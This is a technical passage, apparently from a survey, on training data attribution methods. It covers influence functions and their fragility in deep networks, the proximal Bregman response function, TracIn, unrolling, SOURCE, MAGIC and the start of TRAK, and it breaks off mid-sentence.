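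If training stops early, the average gradient g isn't zero, so a Newton step from the current parameters has two parts. One is −H⁻¹g, the movement that further training would have caused anyway, and the other is the response to reweighting z. Koh and Liang show that the first part is approximately the same whichever example we reweight, so it shifts all the predicted effects on a query by about the same amount. The influence formula estimates only the response to reweighting z, but it can still rank the examples.

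Losses with sharp corners cause a different problem. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss falls in a straight line until an example is classified correctly by a safe margin, then stays at zero. The second derivative is zero on both sides of this corner, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner, and the influence estimates were much too large. Koh and Liang then recalculated influence for the same trained model using a slightly rounded version of the loss. The new estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the true changes in the original loss.

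### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, which satisfies its assumptions. Their model had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 MNIST images. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, and they report that the pattern held for other test images.

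The stochastic recursion was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps each. These took 50,000 single-example products in total, fewer than one iteration of conjugate gradients would need on this dataset. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. The setting favoured the formula because there were about seven training images per parameter, so the average image had little leverage.

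For a harder test, they used a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) with 2,616 parameters. They trained it on a tenth of the MNIST training images to reduce the compute needed for repeated retraining. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they set the damping to 0.01. Across the 100 most influential training images for a test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

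To measure the actual changes, Koh and Liang removed each image and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The result therefore shows that the formula can predict how a trained network adjusts to losing an example, but doesn't show that it can predict how a newly trained network would differ. Any change in loss from the extra steps themselves wouldn't have affected the correlation if it was about the same in all 100 cases. Later researchers found much weaker agreement between the formula's predictions and the results of retraining in deeper networks.

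Han and colleagues tested BERT by removing larger groups of training examples. For each query, they retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10%, using five random initialisations. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model's average confidence in its original prediction fell by 6.0%, compared with 1.7% after removing a random 10%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 11.6%, while random removal left it almost unchanged. Removing the examples with the most negative scores raised confidence by only 0.2% on the first task and 2.0% on the second. Choosing by score therefore identified supporting examples as a group much better than random choice did, but this test doesn't measure whether the individual scores were accurate.

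### Finding faults in training data

Koh and Liang also tried to trace a model's errors to their source using influence. They trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the 4 remaining children were readmitted cases. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

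The cause was not apparent from the model's parameters, because the feature that marked a patient as a child was one of 127, and 14 others had larger coefficients. But when Koh and Liang calculated influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. The child who had not been readmitted strongly supported the correct answer, and the other three strongly opposed it. However, Koh and Liang had planted this fault themselves, in a model simple enough for the formula to work well. Someone investigating a real fault would not know in advance what to look for.

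Wrong labels are a more common fault. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam and flipped the labels of a random 10%. To decide which emails a person should check first, they calculated each email's influence on its own loss,

(1/n) ∇L(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*),

which estimates how much worse the model would do on the email if it had not trained on it. A high value suggests that the model fits the label only because it saw that label in training, as one would expect of a wrong one. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking emails in this order found the errors faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

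## Why do influence functions miss the retrained result in deep networks?

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a network with only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether the estimates are also accurate in other networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi began with a network small enough to invert its Hessian exactly, then worked up to networks trained on ImageNet.

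### The early tests

In their smallest test, Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five units on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. They picked the test flower with the highest loss and the one-sixth of training flowers with the most estimated influence on it. They removed each of these training flowers separately and continued training from the existing parameters. The Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping, and the formula gave inaccurate estimates of how far the parameters would move.

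Network size also seemed to matter. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, which led Basu and colleagues to suspect that steep curvature makes the approximation worse. Using LiSSA instead of the exact inverse lowered the correlations only slightly, so approximate inversion was not the main problem.

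They then repeated Koh and Liang's test on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images were often good, but their Spearman correlation with the retrained results ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlation was much weaker for training images at the 30th percentile of influence. Koh and Liang's good result therefore depended partly on checking only the most influential images.

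On MNIST, the Spearman correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.22 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, compared with 0.87 for the small network. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for VGG13, a 13-layer network, was 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it, so weight decay doesn't always help.

For each of two ImageNet test images, Basu and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring training images one at a time and trained for two more passes through the data each time. All the correlations were below 0.15. But when they gave the original model the same extra training with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence against the formula.

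### Doubts about the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, reran the Iris experiments 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, even though the largest eigenvalue still grew with network size. They attributed the disagreement with the earlier work to its lack of statistical tests.

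Epifano and colleagues did not repeat the original Iris experiment exactly. They retrained only the top layer, and they chose which training flowers to remove by loss instead of by influence. Their non-significant result doesn't prove that width and depth have no effect, but it does mean that the Iris results are poor evidence for one. The two teams agreed on larger networks, since Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation on MNIST only for their smallest network.

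They also criticised how researchers measure accuracy. In one pair of examples, both sets of estimates had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the true changes, but only one set followed them closely. Another concern was retraining from the existing parameters rather than from scratch. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during retraining, while on MNIST it jumped about, which suggests that the parameters had left the minimum from which the formula extrapolates. Basu and colleagues had defended this shortcut by showing that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations in the case they checked.

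Epifano and colleagues conclude that flawed tests can't show that influence estimates are wrong. But such tests can't confirm the estimates either, so the dispute didn't settle what a fair test would compare them with.

### Five sources of the discrepancy

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between the result of ordinary retraining and the influence estimate into five parts.

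The *warm-start gap* arises because ordinary retraining starts from the initial parameters (a cold start), while the influence formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, which is closer to continuing training (a warm start). If the loss is strictly convex, both starts lead to the same minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and where training ends depends on the starting parameters.

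Consider a model with two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. It fits one training example when a = 1 and another when a + b = 3, so training on both gives a = 1 and b = 2. If we delete the first example and continue training, the parameters don't change, because the model already fits the second example. If we instead retrain from 0 on the second example alone, gradient descent raises a and b equally and stops at 1.5 each. Removing the first example and retraining therefore changes a by 0.5, but the example's influence estimate is zero because its gradient is zero at the trained parameters.

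The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ*‖², which grows as the parameters move away from their trained values. A damped estimate therefore describes retraining in which the parameters are kept close to those values. Bae and colleagues compare this to continuing training for a limited number of steps.

The *non-convergence gap* arises when the original training stops before it converges. Suppose we are estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training stops at 3 instead of 4. If we delete the 10 and continue training until it converges, the estimate moves to 2, a change of −1. Continuing with all four numbers would have moved it to 4, so the change of −1 combines +1 from longer training with −2 from the deletion.

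The other two parts are errors in the calculation. *Linearisation error* comes from extrapolating along a straight line, and *solver error* comes from approximating the inverse Hessian with a method such as LiSSA. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced this to the software, which used different amounts of damping for the two methods.

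### The proximal Bregman response function

To separate the effect of removing an example from the effect of further training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with an objective that the trained parameters θₛ already minimise, even if training stopped early. If ε is the weight taken away from example z, the new parameters are

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) × Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θₛ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖².

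They call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Here yᵢ(θ) is the network's output on training example i, and D is the Bregman divergence. For an example with label t, it is

D(y, yₛ) = L(y, t) − L(yₛ, t) − ∇L(yₛ, t) · (y − yₛ),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the network's output. This is the height of the loss at y above the straight line that touches it at yₛ. If the loss is the squared error (y − t)², the divergence simplifies to (y − yₛ)². The label has dropped out, and what remains is a penalty for changing the prediction.

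When ε is 0, the optimum is θₛ. When ε is 1/n, which corresponds to removing z, the middle term rewards a higher loss on z. The divergence term penalizes changes to the predictions on the training data, and the last term penalizes large changes to the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the model would change if it stopped fitting z but otherwise changed as little as possible.

In the example where training stopped at 3, with no damping, removing the 10 moves the PBRF from 3 to about 0.67. This change of −2.33 doesn't include the drift towards 4. It is larger than the −2 we would get after full training because the 10 pulls harder on a model at 3 than on one at 4. The influence formula gives −1.75, and the difference of 0.58 is all linearisation error.

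If we use linear approximations for the network's outputs and the loss on z, and a quadratic approximation for the loss inside the divergence, the solution for ε = 1/n is exactly the damped influence estimate that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix. The estimate can therefore differ from the PBRF only through linearisation and solver errors.

### Which gaps dominate

Bae and colleagues measured all five parts by deleting 20 random training examples from each dataset, one at a time. The size of each part is the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set before and after the corresponding change. Output scales differ between models, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

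| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with two hidden layers, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

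The warm-start gap was largest for the FashionMNIST network and the autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. For ResNet-20 and the language model, the non-convergence gap was slightly larger. The calculation errors were tiny except in the language model, where they were still well below the other three.

Influence estimates also correlated much better with the PBRF than with retraining. For a network with two hidden layers, Bae and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.03 with leave-one-out retraining and 0.97 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the correlations were 0.09 with cold-start retraining, 0.02 with warm-start retraining and 0.81 with the PBRF. Each correlation is uncertain because there were so few deletions per model, but the contrast appeared in every network they tested this way. They also chose their deletions at random, whereas Koh and Liang deleted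 top-ranked examples, for which Basu and colleagues had found the best agreement.

Weight decay reduced all five parts of the discrepancy, and longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap. More damping lowered the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it can bring the formula closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from real retraining. Wider networks had less linearisation error. Depth had no clear effect, which agrees with Epifano and colleagues rather than Basu and colleagues.

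Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative standard for judging influence estimates, since it can still be used to find influential or mislabeled examples. They also argue that the non-convergence gap is an advantage of the PBRF, because someone who wants to know the effect of the data doesn't want it mixed with the effect of longer training.

The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss. In the model with parameters a and b, the PBRF and the influence formula both give zero for the first example, although training without that example would have produced different parameters. Both may also give values near zero for any example that shaped training early on but that the finished model fits easily. Someone who wants to know what the model would have been like if a photograph had never been collected needs the cold-start result, and a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't show that influence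 functions predict it.

Researchers have still adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) both use a damped Gauss-Newton matrix and treat the PBRF as the quantity to estimate. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid the original form's unrealistic assumptions.

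### Predicting a distribution of models

The PBRF describes changes near one trained model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models that depends on the training data. The difference between one run that includes an example and one that doesn't then reflects both the example's effect and the randomness of the two runs. Because of this randomness, a test that compares single runs could show a low correlation even if the method predicts the shift in the distribution well.

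An example's distributional influence is how removing it changes the distribution of an output. One can measure this by the change in the mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

To estimate it without retraining, they train several models on the full dataset and use unrolling, which differentiates through the training steps, to estimate how each model's parameters would have differed without the example. They then compare the outputs of the shifted models with those of the originals. When they removed a subset of Concrete, a small regression dataset, the predicted distribution was closer to that of retrained models than the original distribution was, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. This is a modest standard, because a prediction can meet it by moving only part of the way toward the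 retrained distribution. On MNIST, they also used the method to find images whose removal would change an output's variance much more than its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

The link to influence functions comes from following the estimated shift r through training. Averaged over random batches, each step with learning rate η updates it to

r ← (I − ηH) r + (η/n) ∇L(z, θ).

The second term adds the push that the model no longer gets from z, and the first shrinks the existing shift in directions where the loss curves upwards. If the Hessian and gradient stay constant, and the loss curves upwards in every direction, r settles where the two effects balance, at

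r = (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is the influence formula for removing z. In a real network the Hessian and gradient keep changing, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolling when training runs for long enough. Unlike the original derivation, their proof doesn't require a convex loss, so it gives a reason to use the formula for neural networks.

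Training can take very many steps to get close to the balance point in flat directions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01, each step closes only a thousandth of the remaining distance. A network trained for a few hundred steps would therefore shift much less in that direction than the undamped formula predicts.

But random variation can't explain all the poor results. Bae and colleagues started their cold-start runs from the original initial parameters and reused the original batch order for the length of the original training. This removed most of the random variation, yet the correlations were still close to zero. A tiny change in the data may still have sent training towards a different minimum. In that case, the change in the data did cause the difference, but no calculation around the final parameters could have predicted it.

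### Covariances instead of an inverse Hessian

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* keeps the idea of reweighting an example but avoids inverting the Hessian, which may have no inverse. It replaces the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution over nearby parameters that favors those with lower training loss.

Suppose the probability of θ is proportional to e^(−total training loss). If we give example z slightly more weight, parameters that fit z badly become less likely. The average loss on a query q then falls at a rate equal to the covariance

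Cov(L(q, θ), L(z, θ)).

When the covariance is positive, parameters that fit z well also tend to fit the query well, so z supports the query. We can estimate the covariance without inverting a matrix, by sampling parameters and recording the two losses for each sample.

When the loss is close to a quadratic around its minimum, the covariance is approximately the ordinary influence score. For example, suppose a model fits the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, and the 10 is both the training example and the query. The influence estimate is 18 and the covariance is 18.03. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula ignores, and it could be large in a network, where the loss surface is much less regular. Retraining without the 10 actually increases the loss on it by 28. Both estimates are far from this because they are rates of change for a slight reweighting,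 extrapolated to a full removal.

The paper reports that the method achieves state-of-the-art results at predicting the outcomes of retraining and scales to networks with billions of parameters. Using the covariance solves the problem of a Hessian that has no inverse, but it does less to close the warm-start gap. The samples stay near one trained model, so they carry little information about a different minimum that training might have reached without the example.

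### Removing groups of examples

Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups of images because the effect of a single image is hard to measure in a large dataset, but the effect of a larger change is also harder to extrapolate.

If we remove both the 3 and the 10 from the same four numbers, the mean falls from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5. Adding the two influence estimates gives −1.25, only half of the true effect. The two numbers supply half of the curvature, and the ordinary formula assumes that this curvature is still there after they are gone. Several corrections are possible:

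- Dividing each estimate by 1 minus that example's own leverage, here 1/4, and then adding them gives −1.67.
- A second-order correction, which also follows how the slope changes as the group loses weight, gives −1.875.
- Dividing the sum by 1 minus the leverage of the whole group, here 1/2, gives −2.5, the exact answer.

The leverage of a whole group is harder to compute in a large model because it depends on how the members' curvatures overlap. Correcting each example separately takes less computation and can be enough when the group is a small part of the dataset, as in the logistic regression tests by Rubinstein and Hopkins. Basu, You and Feizi published a second-order formula for groups in 2020. Epifano and colleagues point to its promising results but note that it requires more computation and that choosing the best group is difficult.

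These corrections deal with linearisation error, which was the smaller problem in most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested. When they removed more of an MNIST network's training data, the linearisation error rose sharply, so the corrections should matter more for large groups of examples. But the warm-start gap also grew, and rescaling an estimate made around the old parameters can't close it.

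Early results for groups in deep networks were poor. Basu and colleagues tested groups of different sizes on ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, and found correlations between estimated and actual effects of 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. They called these results preliminary and used the uncorrected formula. On Iris, with a much smaller network, the estimates were accurate for small groups but not for large ones.

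## What is gained by tracing the whole training run?

Influence functions work from the finished model, so they can miss effects that examples had early in training. A record of the training run contains some of the missing information: which examples the model trained on at each step, its parameters at the time, and what happened afterwards.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed a simple way to use this record, called TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. If each training step uses only one example, we can credit that example with any fall in the query's loss during the step. An example's score is the sum of these falls over all the steps that used it, and the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the whole of training.

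Measuring the query's loss at every step would mean knowing the query before training begins, so Garima and colleagues estimate the changes from gradients. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate, and this lowers the query's loss by about η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ). The practical version adds up this product over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

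TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ).

The formula assumes that the model trains on each example once between checkpoints. It needs no Hessian, which makes it easy to implement.

For a small MNIST network, gradient estimates of the changes at individual steps had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Even so, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. It also notes that outliers with very large gradients can get exaggerated scores.

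Garima and colleagues tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the most plausible wrong class, then ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. The test does not show whether TracIn can predict the result of retraining without an example.

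TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. If a photograph appears twice in the training data, TracIn credits each copy with the loss reductions it produced. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage. It helps explain how the model learned something, but the scores don't show what deleting one copy would do.

### How later steps change an example's effect

TracIn treats each step's contribution as if it lasted unchanged until the end of training, but later steps can shrink or amplify it. Suppose we leave z out of a batch of b examples at step k. After that step, the parameters differ from those of the original run by

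r = (ηₖ/b) ∇L(z, θₖ).

At the next step, both runs train on the same batch, but from slightly different parameters. Their gradients therefore differ by about Hr, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The update subtracts η times the gradient, so the difference between the runs becomes

r − ηHr = (I − ηH) r.

Each later step multiplies the difference by its own factor. After T steps, it is

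(I − ηₜ₋₁Hₜ₋₁) … (I − ηₖ₊₁Hₖ₊₁) × (ηₖ/b) ∇L(z, θₖ), with t = T.

If training used z several times, we add up the differences from each use. We then take the dot product of the total with the query's final gradient, ∇L(q, θ_T), to estimate how much the query's loss would rise without z. This estimate is z's attribution score. The method is called unrolling, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a version of it to predict distributions of models.

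For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies a training example's effect in a direction of curvature 1 by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, so after 20 steps only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, remains. If the gradients haven't changed, TracIn still counts the effect in full and gives the same score to an example from the last step, whose effect is about eight times as large. In a flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, 98% of the effect would remain after 20 steps. With a curvature of −1, the effect would grow to almost seven times its original size.

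The error builds up when training uses an example repeatedly. Suppose training uses z ten times, once every 20 steps, ending at the final step. With a curvature of 1, the earlier contributions have mostly faded, and the total effect is only 1.14 times that of a single use. With a curvature of 0.01, the total is 9.2 times that of a single use. TracIn counts ten full contributions in both cases, so it overstates effects in steep directions compared with flat ones. Influence functions avoid this error because the inverse Hessian divides by the curvature.

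Exact unrolling takes a lot of memory because it must store the parameters from every training step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. For larger models, researchers had unrolled only the last pass through the data, which leaves out all earlier training.

### SOURCE: dividing training into segments

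The same paper introduces SOURCE, which approximates unrolling from a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and assumes that the Hessian, the gradients and the learning rate vary around a constant average within each segment. It also assumes that the Hessians and gradients at different steps are statistically independent.

For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η̄ and average Hessian H̄, the many factors of unrolling then combine into one:

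S = (I − η̄H̄)ᴷ ≈ exp(−η̄KH̄).

This matrix says how much of an earlier effect survives the segment. In steep directions it is close to zero, so the model forgets the effect, while in flat directions most of it remains. If ḡ is the average gradient of z during the segment, the effect of leaving z out of that segment is about

r = (1/n) × (I − exp(−η̄KH̄)) H̄⁻¹ ḡ.

With three segments, the total effect on the final parameters is r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁. The last term is the first segment's effect, r₁, after the second and third segments have changed it.

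The formula for r also gives a reason for damping in influence functions. In a direction with curvature σ, it multiplies the gradient by (1 − exp(−η̄Kσ))/σ. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is about 1 when the curvature is 1 and 9.5 when it is 0.01. The undamped inverse Hessian would give 1 and 100, as if training had continued until it converged in the flat direction too. A damping constant of 1/(η̄K), here 0.1, gives 0.91 and 9.1. With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore close to a damped influence function, but the length and learning rate of training determine the damping, and the gradients are averaged over the run.

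In most experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints divided into three segments. This takes six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation of the Hessian, or three times as much in a variant that averages the parameters within each segment. The tests covered regression, image and text classification, and language modelling, with networks of up to 120 million parameters. SOURCE had the highest LDS when each method used checkpoints from one training run. When scores were averaged over ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

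In the more informative tests, the assumptions of influence functions clearly fail. In one, the researchers corrupted or relabelled 30% of the data and stopped training after three passes. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better on fully trained models, and SOURCE did better than both. In another, the researchers trained a network on digits rotated by several angles and then on digits rotated by a different angle, to see how the first-stage data affected the final model. They had to merge the two datasets to use influence functions, whereas SOURCE could treat the stages as separate segments, and SOURCE again had an advantage.

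### MAGIC: the derivative of one fixed run

SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over different batch orders. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, instead fixes the starting parameters, the batch order and every other random choice, then computes the exact derivative of the model's output on the query with respect to each training example's weight.

MAGIC works backwards through the training run, starting with the gradient of the query's output with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it calculates how the output depends on the weights of the examples in that batch, then converts the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before the step. For plain gradient descent, these conversions multiply the gradient by the same factors (I − ηH) as in unrolling, starting from the last. One backward pass scores every training example for one query. MAGIC can also handle optimisers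 such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, by treating these averages as part of the model's state.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, but storing them all would take too much memory. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which saves the parameters from only some steps and recalculates the rest by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores about log T states and takes on the order of T log T steps of computation.

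Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random parts of the training data and repeating the same run without them. With 1% removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. Its accuracy fell as they increased the share removed to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes in the weights.

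These scores are not comparable with an LDS calculated from random halves of the data and averaged over several runs. Removing 1% of the data is a much smaller change, so a derivative approximates its effect more accurately, and repeating the same run removes the noise between runs.

A later test gave a lower figure for the image classifier. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found an average LDS of 0.91 with 1% of CIFAR-10 removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. Ilyas is also an author of this paper, so the test is not fully independent.

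MAGIC's main drawback is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for the CIFAR-10 classifier. For a single query, this is much faster than TRAK or a standard approximation of influence functions, but those methods can reuse most of their work for later queries. With MAGIC, 1,000 separate queries would take about 250 hours.

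Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can also handle a weighted sum of queries, such as how each training example affects the average loss on a test set. *GUILD* (2026) similarly uses MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, by estimating how each recorded demonstration affects an overall measure of performance.

Recovering separate scores from combined queries is much less accurate than running a separate pass for each query. Chen and colleagues developed a method that chooses which combinations to measure and reconstructs the individual scores from them. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, it had an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for random combinations and 0.91 for separate passes. With 100 passes, its LDS rose to 0.45.

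MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Doubling a slight reweighting should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom note that researchers have found smooth versions of several, but that finding one can take work. Scores from a smooth version apply to a different training run from the one that produced the original model.

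A simpler workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the effects of the data used in those steps. The language model tests had a similar limit, since they covered only fine-tuning and not the effects of pretraining data.

### Sources of error in tracing

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied why estimates based on the training run differ from the true effects of training examples. To find an example's true effect, they left it out of the batch at one step, reran the rest of training with everything else unchanged, and measured the change in loss on a validation example.

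A major source of error was that many unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients are. Omitting an example changes this measure, and therefore the size of later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes these effects and compared it with the usual one on models trained with AdamW. The table gives the Spearman correlations between each formula's estimates and the true effects, at the highest and lowest learning rates tested for each model.

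| Model and data | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

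The AdamW formula did better in every case, but some of its correlations were still very low. On the fully connected network, nearly all the remaining error came from using a linear approximation to carry the example's effect forward. A higher learning rate increased the error at each step, and these errors accumulated over more steps when more of the run remained. For examples from the last few steps, the rankings within each batch were almost perfect at all three learning rates tested on MNIST.

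MAGIC is also a linear approximation, yet it scored much higher in its own paper's tests. Those tests removed hundreds of examples at once from training runs designed to be smooth. Deng and colleagues instead omitted one example from one step, and they didn't test MAGIC, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Deng and colleagues suggest that developers choose data during training by estimating how each candidate example would affect the validation loss K steps later. A larger K captures more of an example's effect but also adds error. On MNIST, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, so they recommend tuning K together with the learning rate. They also recommend estimating the effect with a formula that matches the optimiser. In all four settings, selection with a small or moderate K did at least as well as scoring examples over a complete run and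 then retraining. They expect the complete-run method to remain competitive when learning rates are low or training is short.

### When order and stage matter

If a model has trained almost to convergence on one fixed dataset, unrolling and influence functions should give similar results, so there is less reason to trace the run. Tracing matters more when training stops early or moves from one dataset to another. It also matters for questions about one particular run, but for an average over many runs, the order of examples in any one run is noise. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that step-by-step TracIn almost certainly gives two identical examples different scores, because the model trains on them at different times. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, which is closer to the average effect across runs.

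In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so a training record changes both the model and the data it collects later. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Snapshot of Influence* that existing attribution methods can't follow the effect on later data, partly because one can't differentiate through the random sampling of new data. They therefore apply TracIn separately to each round of data collection and training.

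One study traced how a model in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had seemed to work well or another action had seemed to work badly, largely regardless of the traffic situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one being analyzed. Near convergence, most influence scores were close to zero and were mainly noise, so an analysis of only the final round would have missed both earlier stages.

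## How does TRAK turn a network into a linear model?

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) in 2023. It does most of its computation once and reuses the results for every later query, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass through the training run for each query. TRAK treats a trained network as a logistic regression model, because a simple formula estimates leave-one-out effects well for such models.

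### The formula for logistic regression

Logistic regression chooses between two labels. It multiplies each of an example's features by a parameter and adds up the results to get the log-odds of a label. To keep the signs simple, let f be the log-odds of the correct label:

f(z, θ) = θ · x + b.

Here x lists the example's features, with their signs reversed if the correct label is the second of the two, and b is a fixed offset. Ordinary logistic regression has no such offset, but the linear version of a network needs one. The probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and training minimises the sum of the losses

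L = −log p = log(1 + e^(−f)).

The gradient of this loss is −(1 − p) x, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's correct label. Each example's effect on the parameters is therefore weighted by 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.5 when p is 0.5.

At the minimum, these pushes cancel. If we remove zᵢ, the remaining ones no longer do, and one step of Newton's method estimates where the parameters will settle. The estimated leave-one-out effect on a query q is

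(1 − pᵢ) × x_qᵀ (XᵀRX)⁻¹ xᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

X is a matrix with one row of features for each training example, and R is a diagonal matrix of the values p(1 − p). The Hessian of the total loss is XᵀRX. The divisor 1 − hᵢ is the leverage correction, which accounts for the curvature lost when zᵢ is removed.

### Linearising the network

A network's log-odds aren't linear in its parameters, so TRAK uses a first-order approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

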